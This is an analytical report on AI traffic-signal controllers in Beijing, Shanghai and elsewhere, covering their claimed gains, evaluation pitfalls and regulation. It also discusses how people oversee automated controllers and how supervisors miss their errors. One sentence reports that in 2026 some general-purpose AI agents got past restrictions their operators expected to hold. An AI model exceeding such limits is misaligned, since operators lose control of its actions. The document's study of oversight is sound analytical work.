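Beijing has several signal-control systems, which differ in how much people decide. The navigation company Amap launched one on 16 November 2026 at nearly 100 junctions. *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026), in the city's main official newspaper, 北京日报, describes it as sending suggestions to the traffic police. The system needs no new roadside cameras because it uses data from Amap's users.

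An Amap engineer quoted in 人民網日本語版's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) says that the system revises its timings about every 15 minutes outside rush hour and more often during it. If each of 100 junctions received a proposal every 15 minutes, the police would have 400 to review each hour. At one minute per proposal, that would occupy nearly seven people full time. Advice at this rate may work much like direct control unless officers check only the unusual proposals.

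The same article explains the principle with a 100-second cycle. If traffic is evenly split between two directions, each gets 50 seconds of green. If the split is 80 to 20, they get 80 and 20 seconds. This is close to Webster's rule from 1958, and like that rule it doesn't account for the time pedestrians need to cross. A pedestrian who walks at 1.2 metres a second needs 25 seconds to cross a 30-metre main road, so a 20-second green for the side street is too short unless there is an island to wait on. Applying the usual minimum crossing time would prevent this.

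Counting vehicles through an app can also distort the split of green time. Suppose 600 cars an hour use the main road and 400 use the side street. If 40% of drivers on the main road have the app open, but only 20% on the side street do because most are locals who know the way, the app counts 240 and 80. The side street would then get 25 seconds of green instead of 40. Amap may well correct for this, which it could do by comparing its counts with a few days of camera data. Amap also recommends routes, so it could send more drivers to a junction it has just sped up, and the higher count could then lead to more green time there.

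In Haidian district, a system with its own cameras controls 19 junctions. According to 北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), it can generate about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested.

A longer green also delays everyone on the cross street, so whether it reduces total waiting depends on who is counted, as with older signals. An official involved in the Haidian project says its cameras capture pedestrians as well as vehicles, so the program could count pedestrians too, but whether it does is not public.

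Chaoyang district has gone furthest towards automation. Its system runs 62 junctions, mostly along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area, with five linked agents that coordinate, diagnose, optimise, control and evaluate. The contractor, Qianfang Technology, described how they work in 北京日报's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). The diagnosing agent checks for more than 30 kinds of event, such as a queue that blocks the previous junction, and identifies the cause. The optimising agent writes a new timing plan, and the control agent sends it to the signals. A full round of checks takes 15 to 20 minutes. The contractor calls this a closed loop and mentions no step at which an officer approves a plan, although the district installed the system under the guidance of the traffic police.

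### The operators' case

Operators have good reasons to want these systems. Officers used to spend the rush hour watching trouble spots and changing signals by hand. Software can monitor every junction all night and detect a green light that nobody is using. In Shanghai, the time to raise a congestion alert fell from 5–10 minutes to 5–10 seconds. A queue that goes undetected for ten minutes may already have blocked the next junction.

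A veteran Shanghai officer told 新华社 that more than half the force used to be occupied with traffic jams each morning. The police say that these officers now do more enforcement and road-safety work. The commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, also lists crashes, emergencies and school crossings as better uses of their time. It calls for plans to return the signals to manual control if sensors or networks fail. Neither city has published the number of hours saved, but the saving is plausibly large.

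Alibaba has said that City Brain also roughly halved the time ambulances took to reach patients in one Hangzhou district by clearing signals ahead of them. That could justify much of the system's cost even if the average driver gained nothing. However, cities can give ambulances green lights with much simpler equipment, so faster ambulances are not evidence that the AI times signals well for ordinary traffic.

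The systems are also cheap compared with new roads. West Allis, Wisconsin, spent about $770,000 of state money on AI signals at 12 junctions on a street that was about to receive traffic from a freeway under reconstruction. The alternative was to widen roads temporarily.

### The reported gains

| Place | Reported result | Who measured it | Baseline and period | Counted besides vehicle speed or delay |
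|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 360 junctions | Speed up 12.9% | Police, from an outside company's navigation data | Before the system; dates not given | Traffic volume at some sites |
| Shanghai, 1,800 junctions | Speed up 11.9% | Not stated | Not stated | Conflicts with cyclists at one junction |
| Haidian, 13 junctions | Speed up about 21% | Not stated | Before the system; dates not given | Nothing |
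| Chaoyang, 62 junctions | Delay down at least 15% at main junctions | Not stated | Ten weeks of operation at most | Stops on main roads, down 25.2% |
| Beijing, nearly 100 junctions | Stopped time down 19.4% | Not stated; announced with Amap's launch | Before the system; dates not given | Traffic volume at two junctions |
| West Allis, 12 junctions | Delay down 25.2% | City, which gets its metrics from the system | Before the system; dates not given | Red-light running, down 7.4% |

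None of these results includes pedestrians' waiting time, delay to bus passengers or crashes, and none gives separate figures for side streets. The systems did not necessarily make any of these worse. The Wujiaochang plan probably helped cyclists, and fewer drivers running red lights in West Allis should mean fewer crashes.

Omitting results for each approach matters because an overall average can hide slower traffic on side streets. If 900 cars an hour on a main road speed up from 20 to 24 km/h while 100 on a side street slow from 20 to 12, the average speed of all cars rises by 14%, but a trip along the side street takes two-thirds longer. Navigation companies record where each car is, so a city could use their data to publish results for each approach without installing anything.

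Shanghai has published three sets of results in one year, which makes it possible to check them against each other.

| Date | Junctions | Speed gain at single junctions | On key roads | In whole areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 360 | 12.9% | – | – |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12% |
| December 2026 | More than 1,800 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 10.6% |

If the first 360 junctions kept their gain of 12.9%, the 840 added by July must have averaged only about 0.3% for the overall gain to fall to 4.1%. The 600 added by December would then have had to average 27.5% for it to rise to 11.9%. More likely, the police changed the baseline, the season or the way they averaged, or retuned many of the earlier junctions in the autumn. The gains for roads and areas are steadier and so somewhat more credible.

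Shanghai's original 12.9% does not match the average speeds reported with it, which rose 12.2%, from 21.87 km/h to 24.53. Averaging each junction's percentage separately could explain the gap. Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) attributes the most striking result, a 51.2% rise in speed beside Changhai Hospital, to a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand, so the gain did not come from signals alone. The AI identified the cause of the jam, a full hospital car park, and suggested the lane.

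*Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a summary from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports a 15.6% rise in average speed and a 32.5% fall in travel time on major roads in Tongzhou, a Beijing district where AI controls more than 400 junctions. Over a fixed distance, driving 15.6% faster cuts travel time by only 13.5%, and a 32.5% cut would require driving 48% faster, so the two figures must cover different trips or use different kinds of average. The summary also acknowledges problems with incomplete data and unusual conditions.

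West Allis estimates an economic benefit of $25.5 million over five years and a benefit-cost ratio of 71 to 1. Dividing that benefit by the $770,000 of state funding would give a ratio of about 33 to 1, which would still be excellent if the delay figures are right.

### What else could have changed

Nearly all these results come from comparing traffic before and after a system started, and many other things change in the meantime. In *A Causal Inference Approach to Eliminate the Impacts of Interfering Factors*, Ma, Karimpour and Wu (2023) note that such comparisons are common in traffic engineering and propose a statistical method for removing the effects of outside factors.

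The simplest correction is to compare the AI junctions with similar junctions that did not get the system. Suppose speeds at the AI junctions rise from 20 km/h to 23, a gain of 15%, while speeds at the comparable junctions rise from 20 to 22 because schools have closed for the summer. The system accounts for only one of the three extra kilometres an hour, a gain of under 5% over the 22 km/h expected without it.

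Chaoyang's results may have this problem. 北京交通广播's *“AI 交警”上岗！朝阳区 62 个路口 “灯随车走* (2026), from the city's traffic radio station, dates the start to mid-June, and the results came out in late August. Beijing's schools were on holiday for much of that time. If the baseline was an ordinary spring month, some of the 15% change would have happened anyway. A comparison with the previous summer would avoid this.

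In a part of Shanghai with 20 connected junctions, speed rose by 13.2% even though traffic rose by 14.9%, so fewer cars cannot explain the improvement. Some of the added cars may have come from nearby streets, which would have eased traffic there too. Others may have been making new trips of the kind that road widening attracts. If so, the gain in speed could shrink over several years, and there are no published results covering that long for any of these systems.

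The published gains also depend on how good the old timings were. According to the newspaper, Haidian's system replaced signals that ran on the same timings all day. Any competent adjustment should improve on that, including manual plans for different hours or one of the adaptive programs that engineers have used since the 1970s. A city that already maintains its signals well should expect smaller gains from AI.

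No outside evaluator or failed trial appears in the public accounts of the Shanghai, Beijing and West Allis systems. The absence of failures is unsurprising, since most of these accounts began as announcements by police, companies or city governments, which would have little reason to publicize a system that was switched off after poor results. The figure closest to a weak result is Shanghai's own 4.1% in July, which the city deserves some credit for publishing.

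### Systems that grade themselves

Some operators rely on the controller to measure its own success. Chaoyang has an agent for this purpose. In Shanghai, one of the main results from Wujiaochang is that the number of alerts the system issued about conflicts between cars and cyclists in the evening rush hour fell from more than 300 a day to just over 20.

Alerts can fall because the street got safer or because the software changed. Shanghai's congestion alerts, whose accuracy rose from 84.4% to 96.7%, give a rough idea of how much a software change can matter. At the lower accuracy, 844 of every 1,000 alerts are real. Software that caught the same 844 at the higher accuracy would issue about 873 alerts, or 13% fewer, with no change on the road. Alerts at Wujiaochang fell by over 90%, and a red light that stops cars from turning across cyclists ought to prevent conflicts, so most of the fall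 there probably reflects a safer street.

A blind spot shared by the controller and its evaluation is more worrying. If cameras miss cyclists in heavy rain, the controller gives them too little time, and the evaluation, which uses the same cameras, records no cyclists waiting. Retraining on the system's own records would not reveal the error, but someone at the junction with a stopwatch would find it within an hour.

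Choosing among many plans can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose Haidian's program generates 200 equally good plans, and its prediction of the delay under each is typically off by 5%, with independent errors. The plan with the lowest predicted delay will look about 14% better than the average plan purely by luck. This would affect any evaluation that used the program's predictions to estimate what the rejected plans would have done, but not the speeds measured on the street afterwards, which are what Haidian reports.

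Cities already collect better evidence for other projects. Beijing's Xicheng district reported 30% fewer crashes, 22.7% fewer violations, a 50% improvement in cyclists' passage and 23% fewer traffic complaints to the city's hotline after it redesigned a junction at Changchun Street (京报网, *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善*, 2026). A single junction has few crashes, so 30% fewer might mean seven instead of ten. Across Shanghai's 1,800 junctions, the numbers would be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance, and crash reports and complaints come from outside the signal system.

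An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. Minnesota had to switch off every ramp meter for eight weeks to learn what effect they had, but a city with AI signals could run its old timings in alternate weeks in a few randomly chosen districts and compare everyone's waiting times. Drivers would lose a lot of time only if the old timings were much worse, which would itself show that the AI signals were helping them.

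## How city-scale controllers are and could be overseen

Shanghai's police have not published exactly what their signal controller minimises, and the main European and American rules on AI in infrastructure would not require them to. These rules mostly concern safety, security and record-keeping. A controller with a badly chosen objective can satisfy all of them, so finding the fault often depends on methods that a city adopts voluntarily.

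### What the rules check

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the objective. It treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These rules take effect on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They were due in August 2026, but lawmakers amended the Act to postpone them, partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one standard. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties on risk management, data and human oversight stayed the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly bought time.

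The maker of a high-risk system will have to record what it is meant to optimise and assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An inspector could therefore find out the objective and challenge it if it endangered people. But nobody has to judge whether the objective distributes delay or cost fairly, so a signal plan that made every pedestrian wait another half-minute would probably pass inspection.

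Many controllers may also fall outside the category. The Act's preamble, as published in 2024, describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A signal-timing program does not fit this description well. The formal definition also covers parts whose failure endangers people, but traffic signals have separate hardware that prevents conflicting greens, so an operator could argue that a bad timing plan only causes delays. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude much traditional mathematical optimisation from the definition of AI. A water utility that schedules its pumps with a conventional optimiser may therefore have no duties under the Act, even though it might have many if it used a learned controller with the same objective.

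The 2024 text also exempts infrastructure from the provisions most likely to reveal a bad trade-off. Public bodies that use high-risk AI must usually assess its effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by its decisions can usually demand an explanation, but neither rule covers infrastructure. Makers register infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the public EU database, and they check their own compliance. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed description of how a grid works could help an attacker, but this does not explain why cities are exempt from assessing the effects on residents even privately.

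The nearest American equivalent is voluntary guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries. It covers computers that control physical equipment, including dams and traffic systems. The agencies recommend listing every AI component, logging its inputs and outputs, testing it away from live equipment, and setting thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. They also recommend limiting AI's active control when no human is involved. They advise operators to keep checking that the AI meets "the organization's objectives", but the guidance does not address whether those objectives are right, so a traffic department could follow all of it and still ignore pedestrians.

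The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the grid, but its most prominent recent work on AI concerns data centres as customers. Its draft rules would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and the grid operator PJM sent federal regulators separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These proposals address how AI's electricity use affects the grid and do not cover the use of AI to run it.

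NERC has also reviewed its security standards with AI in mind. In a survey for the review, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks, and the recommendations in *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) include nothing specific to AI controllers. The low ranking may be sensible while grid operators use AI mainly for advice. For example, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of forecasts and recommendations for the people running the Texas grid.

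Even when an AI model only advises operators, its recommendations can change without anyone approving the change. NERC requires utilities to track and test changes to important grid computers, but a vendor can update a model and alter its recommendations without changing anything the utility tracks, according to AMPYX CYBER's *AI Change Management for Utilities*. The firm sells training and advice on this subject, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out the gap, but the claim is plausible. An untracked update could also change the weights in an objective. In several incidents in 2026, none of them at a utility, general-purpose AI agents pursuing their tasks got past restrictions that their operators had expected to hold.

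Algorithm registers are meant for the public. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in September 2020, with entries that describe each system's purpose, data and human oversight. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year. Registers document systems, and an entry would reveal a system's objective only if it were specific enough. For example, "improving traffic flow" could describe either a program that counts vehicles or one that counts people. In *Dutch Comfort* (2022), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen object that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered only a limited number of systems and risked becoming "ethics theater".

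### Letting elected officials choose

If an objective involves a trade-off, a city can publish the trade-off and let elected officials decide how to make it. Analysts run the model many times with different weights, discard any plan that another plan beats on every count, and present the rest with their effects on each group. Rider's trade-off parameter made this possible for New York's fire companies in the 1970s.

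Councillors would do better to vote on the outcomes a controller would produce than on the weights in its objective. In the water tower example, any penalty below 10 cents for each missing cubic metre leaves no fire reserve, so it makes no difference to the reserve whether councillors choose 1 cent or 9. They could more usefully choose between a daily bill of €60 with no reserve and one of €90 with enough water to fight a fire for two hours.

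Many models can also calculate a "shadow price" for each protective limit, which is how much the objective would improve if officials relaxed the limit by one unit. For the fire reserve it is 10 cents a day per cubic metre, so the council can see that 300 cubic metres cost €30 a day and ask whether a second pump with its own generator would be cheaper. The method works less well for school buses because the number of buses must be whole, so analysts have to solve the problem again for each version of the limit.

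A Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food has tried a more direct kind of participation. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations compare possible deliveries. The program built a model of each person's preferences and used these models to cast votes on where each donation should go. Taking part made people more aware of how the algorithm worked and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. But everyone involved wanted the charity to succeed, whereas drivers and residents arguing over a shortcut have no such shared goal.

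Timing is the harder problem for elected bodies. Boston's residents endorsed general aims before they saw their own schools' start times, and their anger then forced the district to withdraw its plan. Publishing the school-by-school results before the vote would have brought out that anger while officials could still change the weights. It might also have killed the plan, including the parts that helped poorer teenagers, because families who stand to lose a good start time are usually easier to organise than those who might gain one.

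### Limits on the worst result

A hard limit protects people whom a controller would otherwise make worse off to improve a total. Minnesota's four-minute maximum wait at ramp meters did this, but increased overall delay. But such a limit does not stop waits from rising to the maximum. If holding cars for four minutes improves freeway traffic, an optimiser will hold them that long, even where drivers used to wait only two.

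Some designers therefore put the longest wait into the objective. Suppose one driver waits ten minutes and 1,000 others wait one minute each. A controller that minimized only the longest wait would save that driver one minute even if it added 30 seconds to everyone else's wait, or 500 minutes in total. A controller that minimized the sum of the squared waits would add at most about half a second to each of the other waits, or roughly nine minutes in all, for the same saving. Engineers sometimes choose squares for convenience, but squaring, like weighting, determines how much delay the controller will impose on some people to spare others.

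Limits can also conflict. In a severe power shortage, a utility may be unable to keep both hospitals and gas compressors on while limiting every other customer's outage to four hours. The program will then break whichever limit carries the smallest penalty, as California's did when it put exports ahead of local customers. Officials who set limits also need to decide which ones to relax first, preferably before a shortage.

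### Measuring the outcome as well as the proxy

Auditors can check a proxy by measuring the outcome it stands for, but the outcomes people care about most are often rare. Suppose each junction in a city has five injury crashes a year, and a new signal controller raises the rate by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard, an auditor would need data on about 1,650 crashes before the change and slightly more after it. Collecting that data would take a year before and a year after the change at 330 junctions. Shanghai has enough junctions, but Chaoyang district, with 62, would need more than five years of data for each period.

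Smaller cities could pool their results or count more frequent events, such as near-misses. Near-misses are a proxy, so someone has to check that they correlate with crashes, both before and after the new controller starts running. The correlation may not hold under the new controller, just as the one between speed and short trips did not hold in the merging experiment.

The audit also has to be independent of the controller. If engineers reward the controller for reducing near-misses detected by its own cameras, it may shift them to places the cameras do not cover. A city can reduce this risk by keeping some measurements, such as hospital records, out of training. The city should also break down the audit results by group.

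### Switching it off for a while

In 2006 Stockholm combined a trial with a vote, going further than Minnesota's ramp meter shut-off. From January to July, drivers paid to enter or leave the inner city at busy times. The city then stopped charging and held a referendum in September. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who has worked on the scheme, reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges: an overview* (2014) that traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. About a third of residents had supported the charge before the trial, and just over half of the city's voters approved it in the referendum.

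The outcome in Stockholm also depended on whose votes counted. Several suburban municipalities, whose residents also paid the charge, held their own referendums, and most of them opposed it. The national government followed the city's result. A road toll is simpler than a signal controller, but the same problem would arise if one district voted on signals where commuters from another had to wait.

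Trials work best when people and traffic adjust within weeks. They miss slower effects, such as families moving further out because the freeway is faster. They are also unsuitable where one bad day could be disastrous, such as when testing a dam would mean switching off its flood controls. Operators of dams and power grids have to rely on simulations and records of past events, and therefore on the models that a trial would have tested.

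### Advice first, control later

A city can run a new controller alongside its staff for some months before connecting it to anything. The controller proposes an action, the staff take their own, and engineers study the cases where the two differ most. CISA recommends a similar progression, from dedicated test equipment to more realistic setups and only then to live operation.

From 2016, an AI system that Google built with DeepMind, its AI research company, recommended cooling settings to data centre staff. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes giving the system direct control within limits that the operators set. A local control system checked each instruction again, and staff could take over at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over the following months. Cooling is an unusually easy case, because almost everyone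 agrees that a data centre should use less power as long as the machines stay cool enough.

Running the program in parallel with the staff finds crashes, bad data and absurd proposals, but it can miss a feedback loop because drivers are still responding to the staff's signals. The program might look excellent for six months and then attract thousands of extra cars to a side street once it takes over. Agreement with the staff also looks like a good sign, even if neither the staff nor the program counts pedestrians.

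### How well people catch automated errors

Most rules assume that a person watching the controller will notice when it goes wrong. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare faults and take over when something has gone wrong, and that they do both jobs badly. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour.

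Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) measured the effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers did several tasks at once in a flight simulator while an automated system looked for engine faults and missed some of them. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. An officer who oversees 100 junctions while answering the phone is in a similar position to the volunteers with several tasks.

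People can perform worse with a flawed computer aid than with no aid. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some students in a simulated cockpit a computer aid and left others with only the instruments. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the key events, while those with it responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to report. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

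These participants were students in laboratories, and experienced professionals may do better. But *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014), found a broad pattern across 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, while making them worse at coping when it failed. The losses were greatest when the automation moved from presenting information to choosing what to do, as Beijing's and Shanghai's newer signal systems have done.

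Supervisors also have to deal with false alarms, which CISA advises operators to compare with the number of real problems. Suppose the 100 Beijing junctions send officers 400 proposals an hour, or 9,600 a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A filter flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. Officers will see about 490 flags a day, of which nine are real. An officer who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row will find it easy to dismiss the next flag. Raising the filter's threshold for flagging reduces false alarms but lets more harmful proposals through unseen.

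Even an alert supervisor may miss a wrong objective, because the controller will seem to be working, as the ramp meters did to the engineers who ran them. A supervisor can catch this kind of fault only if someone has told them whose delays to check.

The AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring makers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and can override or stop the system. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green warns that these policies can also make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame onto the person watching it. Green proposes instead that an agency should have to show beforehand, with evidence open to public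 review, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

This seems right for city controllers, and it would be fairly easy to test. Engineers could insert harmful plans among the proposals that officers review, with a safeguard to prevent those plans from being carried out, and count how many the officers catch. If they catch only a third, the city should not describe their approval as a safety measure.

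### Taking over by hand

Manual fallback protects a city against software that fails altogether, provided that someone still knows how to do the job. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Even pilots who rarely practised could still handle the controls well. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Traffic officers and dam operators would probably lose the same kind of skill first, because deciding when to open a dam's gate, for example, is harder than opening it.

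*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory, raises the longer-term concern that, as grids become too complicated for people to manage unaided, staff may get used to not understanding a system that the AI itself depends on. Regular drills would help with everyday skills, but they would help less with a grid that nobody could run by hand even under the best conditions.

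The fallback also goes out of date. Traffic signals that lose their AI controller usually revert to fixed timings, and M. C. Bell and R. D. Bretherton estimated in *Ageing of Fixed-Time Traffic Signal Plans* (1986) that the benefit of such timings declines by about 3% a year as traffic changes. If a city stops updating its old plans once the AI is installed, switching the AI off ten years later may be very disruptive, and the city may keep a bad controller for that reason.

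Some systems can fail too fast for people to take over, as happened in the final cascade in Spain and Portugal. The fallback then has to be automatic, and people can only choose its rules in advance.

### Outside evaluators and reward reports

Independent evaluators have found many of the faults described in earlier sections. They are most useful when they are in place before a fault appears. California's market monitor already had access to the data and could re-run the market, whereas Louisville's school board hired its reviewers after the first day had gone wrong.

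Outsiders can't check much if companies keep their data private, as most did after the Spanish blackout. A city has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can require the vendor to hand over logs, accept outside tests and disclose the controller's objective. It can also choose an evaluator whose future work does not depend on the traffic department's approval.

Evaluators also need to know what the designers were trying to do. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "reward report" that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, which alternatives they rejected, who is affected, and how they will tell if the system is going wrong. The designers update the report whenever they change the system or discover an unexpected effect, and keep the earlier versions. Ordinary machine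 learning documentation describes a model or dataset at one moment, which is little help if the controller changes the traffic it later learns from.

A reward report for the Minneapolis ramp meters in the 1990s might have listed freeway flow as their objective, noted that the formula left out the queues, and included average waits above ten minutes as a reason to reconsider. When waits at some ramps passed 20 minutes, the engineers would have had to explain in writing why they were keeping the objective. They might well have done so and changed nothing, but a legislator who asked in 1999 would have had a dated statement to challenge.

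Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the idea with several systems, including Project Flow, the traffic software that the merging experiment was based on. These examples show how to write a report but do not test whether reports prevent harm. A vendor could fill one with vague phrases, as companies often do with required disclosures, and a busy city might never read it. Reports would probably work best with a fixed review date and a named official who must renew the objective or change it.

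### Who should set the weights?

Many technical researchers see misspecification mainly as a problem of writing better objectives. Research on learned controllers offers several ways to do this, such as counting people instead of vehicles, penalising behaviour that strays far from normal, and correcting the reward as people object to the results. This view has considerable merit. Boston's planners already had a penalty for moving a school's start time and could have used it more. When a harm comes from an omission that nobody would defend, a long political debate may only delay the fix.

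Others hold that setting the weights is a political decision that engineers should not make. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that public problems have no definitive formulation, because defining the problem goes a long way towards choosing the solution. With ramp meters, for example, the solution is longer queues if the problem is freeway congestion, but shorter ones if it is unequal waiting. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) adds that governments often make such choices by accident when they buy software. Because the purchase looks like a technical matter, nobody holds the hearing or gives the reasons that a new policy would require. On this view, better mathematics can make things worse by making a disputed choice look like a calculation, as it did to the judge in *Towns v. Beame*.

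Defenders of optimisation reply that the usual alternative is the private judgment of officials, which may be worse and is much harder to examine. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes this case for algorithms in general. An algorithm has a stated objective, and outsiders can rerun it with one fact changed to see whether the answer changes, which they cannot do with a planner's judgment. The paper adds that the law must require organisations to keep the data and the design and to let others inspect them. Most of the systems in Beijing and Shanghai would currently fail this condition, at least as far as the public is concerned.

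Past cases give this argument some support. The fire company closures that New York planned long after RAND had left were still mostly in high-need areas. At Wivenhoe Dam, where engineers had wide discretion, judges spent years trying to establish what the engineers had been aiming for.

Comparisons between algorithms and officials are often unfair to both. Critics of an algorithm tend to compare it with careful public deliberation, while supporters tend to compare it with a tired official doing favours. An optimiser still leaves discretion to whoever picks the weights, limits and data, and that person may have less experience of the streets than the official had. But they choose earlier than an official would, and their choices apply everywhere at once and can be written down.

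Writing down a controller's objective is politically difficult. Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges*, point out that policymakers often rely on vague aims to hold together people who want different things. A council can unite behind "safer, faster streets" for years, but its majority may fall apart if it has to decide how many seconds of drivers' time are worth one second of a pedestrian's. Some would see that as a reason to raise the question. But if the council cannot agree on a number, the existing signal timings will go on applying whatever number an engineer chose.

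A city could measure part of this dispute by giving its planners and a program the same set of past cases to decide, with neighbourhood names removed, and comparing how consistently each treats similar places. This would show how much arbitrary variation the city accepts by having people decide. Greater consistency would not prove the program right, because a program applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one.
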